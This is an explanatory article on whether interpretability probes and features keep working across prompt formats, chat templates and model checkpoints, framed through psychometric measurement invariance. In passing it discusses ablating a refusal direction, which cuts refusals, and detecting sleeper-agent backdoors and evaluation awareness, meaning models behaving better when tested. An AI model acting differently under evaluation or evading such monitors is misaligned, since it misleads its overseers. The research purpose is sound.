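# Testing whether interpretability findings hold across chat templates, prompt formats and post-training checkpoints

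## Probes, features, prompt formats and model variants

Interpretability research examines the internal computations of neural networks rather than only their outputs. Much of the work on language models produces something like a measuring instrument. One example is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input and returns a score for a property such as "this statement is true". Another is an internal *feature* that becomes active on requests for harmful instructions. Researchers build these instruments on one version of a model with one prompt format, then often use them on another version or format. Psychologists face the same problem when they give one questionnaire to different groups of people. They call the questionnaire *measurement invariant* if people with the same amount of a trait have the same distribution of scores in every group.

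Suppose a researcher feeds short true statements ("Paris is in France") and false ones ("Paris is in Italy") as plain text to Llama-3.1-8B, a *base model*, meaning that Meta trained it only to continue text. The researcher fits a probe that separates the true statements from the false ones well. To catch false answers in chats, a colleague then runs the same probe, unchanged, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and converse. One answer scores 1.4. Nearly all the plain statements with that score were true. In the chats, 1.4 may still indicate a true answer, or the probe may give that score to almost any text formatted as a conversation.

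Two experiments come close to this case, but one changed only the model and the other only the prompt format. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models using a plain prompt with a few labelled examples. On statements about cities, a truth probe fitted on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe fitted on the Instruct model itself. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested different formats on the same model. Their probes, fitted on bare statements, did well on short conversations that ended in a lie but very poorly when some small talk followed the lie.

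### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Such a list is an *activation*; in Llama-3-8B it has 4,096 entries. Most of the work described here reads the *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum as

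stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

so that the stream at any point equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. Because attention reaches back over the whole prompt, text placed earlier can change the activation of a later token even where that token stays the same. Much of the trouble with prompt formats begins here.

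The usual working assumption is that a property varies along a *direction* in this space. Barez and colleagues treat that as a useful approximation which holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. A *linear probe* depends on it. For an activation h, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

where w is the direction, w · h measures how far h extends along it, and b is an offset that fixes where zero falls. Researchers usually choose w and b by fitting a logistic regression to labelled examples. A cheaper recipe for w is the *difference in means*: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract. It can work with very little data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, computed a direction for breaches of written regulations from ten labelled pairs, though they spent further labelled data on choosing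 the layer and the cut-off.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without labeled data. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one dictionary direction for each nonzero entry, scaled by that entry. Training favors accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries. Each entry in the list is called a *latent*. After training, researchers interpret a latent by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for a common theme. The label they choose therefore depends on the text they searched. If they labeled a latent "dangerous instructions" based on web pages, they still need to check whether that label fits in chats.

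### Adding and removing a direction

High probe accuracy shows that activations differ between two classes of input. To find out whether the model relies on the difference, researchers intervene while it is running. They can add the direction d to the activation,

new h = h + αd

with α setting the strength, and see whether the output moves towards the property. Or they can remove it,

new h = h − (h · u)u

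where u is d scaled to length one. This deletes whatever part of the activation lies along d and leaves the rest alone.

Du and colleagues tested both removing and adding a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". Without intervention, the model refused 98% of the harmful test prompts and none of the harmless ones. It refused 1% of the harmful prompts when they removed the direction, and all of the harmless ones when they added it.

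Few results are this clear, and neither test is conclusive by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a behaviour can survive removal because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Adding a vector can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway largely unrelated to the one the model normally uses.

### Ranking and thresholds

Papers on probes often report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 3 to every score doesn't change it.

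Getting a yes or no from the probe also requires a threshold, which determines its *recall*, the share of positives above the threshold, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of negatives above it. For example, if true statements score around 2 and false ones around −2 on plain text, a threshold of 0 separates them. If the chat format raises every score by 3, true statements score around 5 and false ones around 1. The AUROC within the chats is still perfect, but with the same threshold the probe classifies every false statement as true.

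Even without distribution shift, a classifier with a high AUROC can also miss many positives at a strict threshold. If the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Sadhu and colleagues found that a detector can keep some ability to rank cases even when its threshold works badly. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier they tested on regulatory cases, ranked violations well, with an AUROC of 0.908. But at its built-in threshold, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score to 0.804. Their own difference-in-means direction kept some ranking ability on unseen data sources, with a mean AUROC of 0.728, though a simple word-count classifier matched this. When they carried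 its threshold over unchanged, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

In their conversation experiments, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens shifted the activations of each format and topic to have an average of zero before testing, because they were interested in the direction and expected the offset to depend on the prompt. Their good results on short conversations therefore concern only the direction, w. They acknowledge that nobody could use such a probe on a single new conversation without first finding the right centre for it.

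### What can change between two uses

The smallest change is to the prompt's wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), adding an explicit instruction to assess truth changed the geometry of the fitted probes and how well they generalised across tasks.

Layout covers the order of the parts, the separators, the number of worked examples, and how much text follows the passage of interest. The small talk after the lie was a layout change. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried another as a remedy, ending every prompt with a fixed request to check the conversation for lies, and this greatly improved transfer to the longer conversations. A control request to count letters also helped, though less, so some of the gain seems to have come from making all the prompts end the same way.

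A *chat template* changes more, because it adds fixed markers that show who is speaking. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, while a post-trained model answers it. Developers train models to answer using text that contains these markers, and software inserts the same markers around every later message. The table shows the question as plain text and inside a template derived from ChatML, an early format from OpenAI. It omits the start-of-sequence marker, which can open either version.

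| Order | Plain text | Inside the chat template | Template token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | marker that opens a message | yes |
| 2 | – | the role name "user" and a line break | yes |
| 3 | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | no |
| 4 | – | marker that closes the message, and a line break | yes |
| 5 | – | marker that opens a message | yes |
| 6 | – | the role name "assistant" and a line break | yes |

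Other model families use different markers for the same purpose. A template may also put a system message containing standing instructions before the user's message. The textbook's example is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate.

The table also shows why *token position* counts as a separate variable. Many probes read the last token of the input, which is the question mark in the plain version and the line break after "assistant" in the chat version. Template tokens like this line break carry information of their own, and a probe that reads only the user's words does not read them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn partway through a reply. It found that the signal separating harmful from harmless text was overwhelmingly concentrated in those tokens and much weaker in the words of the reply. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts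 in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Of the latents they classed as chat-only, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

Some designs avoid picking one position. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of misleading reports by AI agents, scores each token the assistant wrote and keeps the highest score. The drawback is that a long transcript has more chances at a high score than a short one.

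Finally, the model itself can vary. Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages, and each stage leaves a version that someone might probe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on about a million example answers to produce an *SFT model*. The recipe then trains this model on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The result is the *post-trained model*. Its users may fine-tune it again on their own data, or *quantise* it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these steps changes the weights and so, to some degree, the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint,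 meaning one saved state of the model during training, degrades when researchers apply it to another.

Researchers can apply a probe to a model that did not write the text. Zhang and colleagues collected transcripts from nine models, ran them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied their probes to its activations. The resulting scores describe how GLM-4.7-Flash processes a misleading report, which may differ from what happened in the model that wrote it.

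### Presence, readout and use

Reports that a finding "transfers" often do not distinguish between three questions: whether the information is still present in the activations, whether it can still be decoded using the same direction, and whether the model uses it.

To test whether information is still present in a new condition, a researcher fits a new probe there. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the information is there in another form. If a new linear probe also fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. A successful probe also needs checking, because a flexible classifier can fit arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced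 in 2019, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real one.

The *frozen probe*, the old w and b applied without refitting, tests readout. It can fail because the direction no longer separates the classes or because the scores have shifted past the old threshold, and the two failures need different repairs. It can also succeed for a reason unrelated to its label. Barez and colleagues discuss a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the detector's direction from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it identified the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99. They attributed this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate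 them. The detector's success is therefore poor evidence that the direction represents danger.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on its activations, and the results often disagree with those of probing. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method could often recover a word's category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found only weakly controlled the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations between images no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.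 The point goes back at least to 2021, when, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed what their probes had identified and found that probe performance need not correlate with importance to the task.

Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B shows why the distinction between readout and control matters when comparing two versions of one model. When Du and colleagues removed the base model's refusal direction from the Instruct model, it still refused 95% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% when they removed the Instruct model's own direction. The Instruct model clearly uses information that leads it to refuse, but the base model's direction does not control its refusals. The experiment does not test readout, which here means whether the base model's direction could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in the Instruct model.

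## Measurement invariance and what it means for activations

In a new setting, a frozen probe's direction or threshold may stop working, and its scores may become noisier. A questionnaire can fail in the same ways when it is used in a second country, and psychologists use a statistical model to distinguish these failures. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, trace the method to a 1971 paper by Jöreskog. They credit Meredith (1993) with the first formal treatment of the different degrees of invariance and the comparisons each one supports.

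### The factor model

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, use attitudes towards immigration as their example. Respondents in Germany and the United States rate, on a seven-point scale, whether immigrants should be welcome, whether they should get support on arrival, and whether the country should encourage them to come. Nobody can observe the attitude itself. The model treats it as a hidden quantity η that influences all three ratings:

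x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the list of ratings. The *loadings* λ are the changes in each rating per unit of the attitude η, and the *intercepts* τ are the expected ratings when η is zero. The *residuals* ε, which average zero, cover everything else that affects a rating, such as a misread question.

Any of these can differ between countries. In country g,

average rating = τ_g + λ_g × average attitude

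so a difference between two countries' ratings may come from the attitudes or from the questionnaire. Suppose one item sounds milder in German, and this raises its intercept from 3 to 3.5. Germans will then rate it half a point higher than Americans who hold exactly the same attitude.

*Measurement invariance* is the absence of such effects. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal condition, which in the notation used here is

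F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of the ratings: once η is known, the group makes no further difference. The groups don't have to score alike, since Germans and Americans may differ widely in attitude.

### The four levels

Researchers usually test this condition in steps. *Configural invariance* requires only that the same items reflect the same trait in every group. The loadings may still differ in size, so Leitgöb and colleagues hold that configural invariance alone does not justify any comparison between groups.

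*Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings across groups. A one-unit increase in the trait then has the same meaning in each group (*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*). A researcher can compare how strongly the attitude varies with age in Germany and in the United States, but can't compare the two countries' average attitudes, because the intercepts may differ.

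*Scalar invariance* adds equal intercepts and permits that comparison, but it often fails. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study by Lommen and colleagues in which soldiers completed a posttraumatic stress scale before and after deployment to Afghanistan or Iraq. The relation between symptoms and answers had changed so much that Lommen and colleagues recommended treating the two sets of scores as separate constructs.

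The statistics do not show why an item fails. Leitgöb and colleagues report that Meitinger tested questions about national pride in five countries and found metric but not scalar invariance. One likely reason, found by asking respondents what they had in mind, is that many Mexicans took "social security system" to refer to violence and public safety.

*Strict invariance* adds equal residual variances. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip it because it doesn't directly affect comparisons of average traits or of associations between traits. It matters a great deal for probes, however, as the derivation below shows.

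### Testing the levels in sequence

The standard procedure fits a series of nested models, each adding equality constraints to the previous one. For each model, a chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures how far the model's implied means and covariances are from those in the data. Extra constraints can only make the fit worse. If they are correct, χ² should rise by about the number of constraints added, and a much larger rise is evidence against them.

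With a large sample, this test rejects constraints over differences too small to matter. Many researchers therefore look at the *comparative fit index* (CFI), which ranges from 0 to 1. A CFI of 0 means the model fits no better than one that assumes the items are unrelated. A common rule is to accept the added constraints if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01.

*Development and validation of the Chinese Acceptance Scale for university students*, a study from Hong Kong, tested whether a questionnaire worked the same way at two points in time, and the two criteria gave different results.

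| Model | Held equal at both times | χ² | Degrees of freedom | p-value for the added constraints | CFI | Drop in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | pattern of items and factors | 2758.18 | 324 | – | 0.900 | – |
| Metric | + loadings | 2776.43 | 341 | 0.57 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| Scalar | + intercepts | 2797.94 | 358 | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| Strict | + residual variances | 2953.56 | 378 | <0.001 | 0.895 | 0.005 |

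The questionnaire passes the metric and scalar steps on both criteria. At the strict step, the chi-squared test clearly rejects equal residual variances, but CFI drops by only half the permitted amount.

The choice of criterion may therefore affect whether a study finds invariance. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed published invariance tests and found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI tended to report higher levels of invariance. Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers seldom test the configural model properly, although every later comparison starts from it. The Hong Kong study is open to this objection because the chi-squared test rejects even its configural model (p < 0.001).

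Sample size will be a worse problem with language models, because a researcher can run tens of thousands of labelled statements through a model in an afternoon. With samples that large, almost any change of format would produce a statistically significant difference. Equivalence tests are more suitable because they check whether a difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance.

If only some items fail, researchers can use *partial invariance*. They let the failing items' loadings or intercepts differ between groups and rely on the remaining items for the comparison. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* used it to compare parents' and adolescents' ratings of the same parenting. It let intercepts differ for several items, including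 one about whether the child will later appreciate the parent's decisions.

Partial invariance usually requires at least two invariant items per trait. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some studies found this too few, but Pokropek and colleagues found in a detailed simulation that partial invariance was sufficient under a range of conditions. A single probe has no other items to fall back on, but if several probes measured the same construct, any that stayed stable could anchor a comparison.

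### From questionnaire items to activations

Researchers have run invariance tests with language models as respondents. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality questionnaire in 2023. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 scale points. The factor model fit poorly even where a common reliability statistic looked good. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, concludes from such failures that either the questionnaire is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all.

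Those studies used the models' written answers. With probes, the entries of the activation replace the questionnaire items, each text replaces a respondent, and a prompt format or model version replaces a country. For a text in condition g, the activation is

h = τ_g + λ_g η + ε_g

Let η be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Then τ_g is the average activation of the false statements, and λ_g is the difference in means between true and false ones. The residual ε_g contains everything that varies among statements with the same label: topic, length, wording. It is noise only for the purposes of the probe, and the model may well use it. (Generalizability theory, a related branch of psychometrics, divides this residual into its sources.)

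Applying a frozen probe gives

w · h + b = (w · τ_g + b) + (w · λ_g)η + w · ε_g

The scores of false statements therefore centre on w · τ_g + b, and those of true statements lie w · λ_g higher. Around both centres the scores spread with the variance of w · ε_g. If the residuals are normally distributed, these quantities fix the whole distribution of scores for each class. The probe score is thus invariant when three numbers stay the same from one condition to the other:

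- w · τ_g, the intercept of the score
- w · λ_g, the gap between the classes
- the variance of w · ε_g, the noise

This assumes equal noise in the two classes; if the noise differs, a researcher has to check each class separately. Real residuals may also have long tails, in which case the false-positive rate at a strict threshold can change even when the mean and variance do not. Comparing the full score distributions guards against missing such a change.

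Requiring a probe's score to stay the same across formats is a much weaker condition than requiring the activation to stay the same. A chat template can change most entries of an activation without affecting the score if the change is orthogonal to w, but even a much smaller change along w can make the threshold unusable. The similarity of average activations in two formats is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular probe will transfer.

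For a probe, configural invariance means that in each condition some direction separates true statements from false ones. A researcher can check this by training a new probe in each condition. If w · λ_g is also equal across conditions, the frozen probe has metric invariance, and differences between scores are comparable. A researcher could then test, for instance, whether a misleading preamble lowers the truth score more in chats than in plain text. If w · τ_g is equal as well, average scores are also comparable. The centring that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens applied set aside the question of whether w · τ_g is equal.

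Survey researchers can usually ignore residual variance because they compare averages, in which residuals largely cancel out. But a monitor built on a probe classifies one text at a time, so that text's residual directly affects the decision. The monitor's error rates at a fixed threshold carry over only if the residual variance is also the same.

### Why two retrained probes can point in different directions

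Training a new probe in the new condition and measuring its angle to the old one can be a badly misleading way to check whether a concept has moved, because the best linear probe depends on the noise as well as on λ.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives the formula for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages, so that μ₁ − μ₀ is λ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which each class spreads widely, and it can rotate the result away from λ. The offset b changes with Σ too.

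A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let λ be (2, 0), so only the first coordinate carries information about truth, and let the noise in each coordinate have variance 1. In format A, the noise in the two coordinates is uncorrelated, and the best probe is (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.92. In format B, the noise has a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because longer prompts raise both coordinates, and the best probe becomes (1, −0.8). The second coordinate still carries no information about truth, but subtracting part of it cancels much of the noise in the first, which raises the AUROC to 0.99.

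The two probes are 39 degrees apart, even though λ is the same in both formats. The frozen probe (1, 0) gives the same distribution of scores in both, so it passes at every level. Someone who looked only at the angle would wrongly conclude that the model represents truth differently in format B.

The difference in means estimates λ directly, without the correction for noise. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what this costs in accuracy. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using plain prompts without a chat template, and computed a series of directions

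w_k ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. When k is small, the direction takes full account of the noise; as k grows, it approaches the difference in means. Some positive k is necessary in practice, because a covariance matrix for several thousand dimensions has no inverse when it comes from fewer examples than dimensions. (For the same reason, nobody can simply fit a standard factor model to all the entries of an activation.)

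For both truthfulness and sentiment, classification was best when k was close to the average within-class variance, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference in means. But the difference in means was better at steering towards truthful answers. When both directions disrupted the model's predictions on neutral text equally, the direction with k at that average variance changed the preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. So a direction that classifies better can steer the model less well, at least for truthfulness in these three models.

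A researcher who has only the old probe can still recover λ. In 2014 Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discussed the same problem for brain recordings. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. For the ideal probe, Sadeghi and Becker show that

Σ_h w ∝ μ₁ − μ₀

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. In the two-dimensional example, this turns both (1, 0) and (1, −0.8) back into multiples of λ.

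Trained probes only approximate the ideal one. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes separate perfectly, a logistic regression with a very weak penalty instead moves towards the solution that maximises the margin between the classes. The difference in means is imprecise in small samples, and it includes anything else that distinguishes the classes. If the true statements are also shorter, for instance, the estimated λ includes the difference in length.

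### Where the analogy strains

In a survey, η is hidden, so psychologists need several items and infer η from how they vary together. In a probing experiment, the researcher supplies η as a label, so the averages of the two classes give τ_g and λ_g directly, even for a single score. The researcher can also put the same statement into both formats, which is like testing a perfectly bilingual person in two languages when they have no memory of the first test.

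The labels, however, describe the text, while the probe may be meant to measure something about the model. Suppose further training makes a model refuse borderline requests that it used to answer, and the harmfulness scores of those requests rise. The probe may have drifted, or the model may now treat the requests as more harmful. Leitgöb and colleagues give a formula for dividing up such a change when the same people answer a questionnaire twice. With α for the average level of the trait, and α′ for its later value,

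change in average answer = Δτ + Δλ × α′ + λ × Δα

The terms with Δτ and Δλ are changes in the measurement, which psychologists call recalibration and reprioritisation. The last term is real change in the trait. If a researcher gives the same labels to the same requests before and after training, Δα is zero by construction, so the whole rise in scores counts as a change in the measurement, even if training changed how the model treats those requests. The researcher needs further evidence to separate the two, such as the model's behaviour on borderline cases.

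Comparing w · λ_g between conditions also assumes that the activations share one set of coordinates. They do when only the prompt changes. A fine-tuned model starts with the coordinates of the model it was trained from, though training may alter how it uses them. Two models trained separately from scratch have no coordinates in common, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions.

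*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers two models that produce identical outputs on every input and compute those outputs from their final activations with the same kind of linear step. It proves that an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, must relate the two models' final activations. The activations can still differ, so a probe trained on one model could give meaningless scores on the other.

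To carry a probe between unrelated models, a researcher therefore needs a map between their activations. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text, without concept labels. If h_A ≈ N h_B + c, then

w · h_A ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

so Nᵀw is the probe to use in model B. A steering direction is a displacement and needs a map the other way, from A to B. Across their twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The loss looks larger in terms of the gap between the classes divided by the noise, of which the carried probes kept 65–79%. Any such result tests the probe and the map together. A poor score may only mean that neutral text was a poor basis for the map.

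### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. In the original condition, the scores of the negatives have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the positives have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The researcher sets the threshold at 1.645 so that 5% of the negatives exceed it. For normal distributions with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

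where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here that gives Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The table shows what happens when the researcher applies the probe and its threshold unchanged after four different changes.

| Condition | Negatives (mean, SD) | Positives (mean, SD) | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
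| All scores rise by 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |
| Gap halves | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.76 | 21% | 57% |
| All scores double | 0, 2 | 4, 2 | 0.92 | 21% | 88% |

If every score rises by 1, scalar invariance fails. AUROC doesn't change, but false positives become five times as common at the original threshold. Raising the threshold by 1, to 2.645, restores the original error rates.

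Halving the gap violates metric invariance, and doubling the standard deviation violates strict invariance. Both reduce AUROC to 0.76, because it depends only on the ratio of gap to noise. With the old threshold, halving the gap eliminates most of the recall and adds no false positives, whereas doubling the noise quadruples the false positives. If the researcher then resets the threshold to allow 5% false positives, recall is 26% in both cases. Readers therefore can't tell which failure occurred if a paper reports only AUROC, or only recall at a recalibrated threshold. In this example, the mean and standard deviation of each class would be enough to distinguish them.

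The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Extra noise may be partly removable, as in format B above, where a retrained probe used a second coordinate to subtract it. The gap may have halved either because the vector λ shrank to half its length, leaving less of the signal, or because λ kept its length but turned 60 degrees away from w, in which case a new probe could recover the signal. Computing the difference in means in the new condition shows which happened.

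In the last row, every score doubles. This changes both the gap and the noise, so the metric and strict levels both fail, but AUROC stays the same. Scale can differ much more than this between models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in their Gemma model, so a threshold in raw units can't be carried over from one to the other.

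### Does it matter if a measure fails?

Exact invariance rarely holds in survey research, and some social scientists think tests for it do more harm than good. Replying to a critic in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained that checks of internal coherence lead researchers to discard constructs that are strongly linked to the very outcomes theory predicts.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that a main reason invariance tests fail is that scales have fixed ends. A country whose average lies near one end has little room for variation, so its items correlate weakly and its loadings differ from those of a country near the middle, even if people in both understand the questions identically. A failed test therefore doesn't establish that they understand the questions differently. The paper also argues that these failures did not matter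 for how well a construct relates to other variables across cultures.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal issue with *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They say existing factor models for ordered categories can handle answers that bunch at the end of a scale. They also find too little theoretical argument for treating a value index as just the sum of its components, with no underlying trait that causes the answers. Their main objection is that links to other variables cannot replace an invariance test, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. *Against the Mainstream* (2023), the response from Welzel's side, maintains that unequal averages on closed scales produce failures of invariance tests as a mathematical artefact. Leitgöb and colleagues see the exchange as evidence that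 researchers still disagree about what invariance means.

Raw probe scores have no upper or lower limit, so the arithmetic objection applies to them only after they are converted to probabilities between 0 and 1, when two quite different scores can both come out near 0.99. Sparse autoencoder latents commonly have a floor at zero, so a format that pushes a latent to zero on most texts will shrink its variation for reasons unrelated to meaning. Running the test on raw scores, or on a latent's value before the floor is applied, avoids much of this problem.

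How much a failed scalar invariance test matters depends largely on how the probe will be used. A probe that ranks true statements above false ones in chats is useful for that ranking even if its intercept and scale differ from those in plain text, and discarding it for failing the test would be wasteful, as Welzel complains. But good ranking within each format doesn't show that a score of 1.4 means the same thing in both. Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument when someone wants to carry a threshold over from one format to another, or to claim that one model version scores higher on deception than another.

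## Telling the concept apart from the prompt format

Before testing whether a probe still works when the prompt format changes, a researcher should check that it measures the concept. If every training example of the concept has the same layout, the probe may have learned the layout instead.

A probe meant to detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, can easily detect prompt format instead. Researchers want to detect evaluation awareness because a model that behaves better in tests than in use would make safety tests misleading. They usually fit a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages people sent to a chatbot. But benchmark questions tend to be multiple-choice items or tidy word problems, and chat messages seldom are, so a probe could do well on this data by using the format, without any information about testing.

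### Crossing concept and format

In a *crossed design*, every value of the concept occurs in every format. With two contexts (evaluation and deployment, meaning ordinary use) and two layouts (benchmark and free-form), that makes four cells. Suppose context and layout each add a fixed vector:

average activation in a cell = τ + λη + γf

Here η is 1 for evaluation and 0 for deployment, and f is 1 for the benchmark layout and 0 for free-form text. The usual training set contains only two of the cells: evaluation prompts in the benchmark layout and deployment prompts in free form. Its difference in means is

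(τ + λ + γ) − τ = λ + γ

and more data of the same kind can't separate the two terms. If γ is much longer than λ, the result is essentially a layout detector.

With all four cells, the researcher can subtract the deployment mean from the evaluation mean within each layout and average the two differences, which cancels the layout term γ and leaves λ. Partial crossing reduces the layout term but doesn't eliminate it. If 80% of the evaluation prompts and 20% of the deployment prompts have the benchmark layout, the overall difference in means is λ + 0.6γ.

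The effects of context and layout may not be additive, and comparing the four cells can also show this. The difference between contexts within each layout is that format's λ_g in the invariance model. If the two differences point in different directions, the language model encodes context differently in the two layouts, and their average may not fit either layout.

### Building the missing cells

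Existing datasets rarely fill all four cells. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled the cells as follows to test probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Layout | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark items |
| Free-form | opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogue reasoning | opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

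Another model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. It first sorted the chat messages by which of the three benchmarks they could plausibly fit, and Devbunova kept only those that fitted one. For MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 then had to write a question with exactly four options, without marking the correct one or mentioning a test.

The cells must not differ in other ways that a probe could use, such as length. The median benchmark question was 248 characters long, and the median chat message was 113. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages from each, which gave 1,076 prompts per set. This matched lengths only between the two cells of the usual comparison, as the rewritten prompts were slightly longer and the MuTual lines were shorter.

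Some of the rewrites also contained an answer, which a real benchmark question would not. A probe trained on the two usual cells labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the faulty rewrites had hidden much of the layout's effect.

*RATE* (2024), which used rewriting to study models that score text, found other faults in the rewrites. The rewriting model often answered questions instead of rewriting them. It also added phrases such as "frustratingly square" to neutral questions, which have no clear sentiment to change.

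A rewriting model may also leave traces of its own style. Devbunova's main table has only one rewritten cell, so any such traces would appear only there. One remedy is to rewrite texts out of their original form and then back, as *RATE* did, so that both sides of a comparison have passed through the rewriting model. Another is to rewrite without changing the layout. Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 put the chat messages into a formal, academic tone while keeping them free-form, and the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation, so neither the rewriting nor the formal tone was enough to trigger that label.

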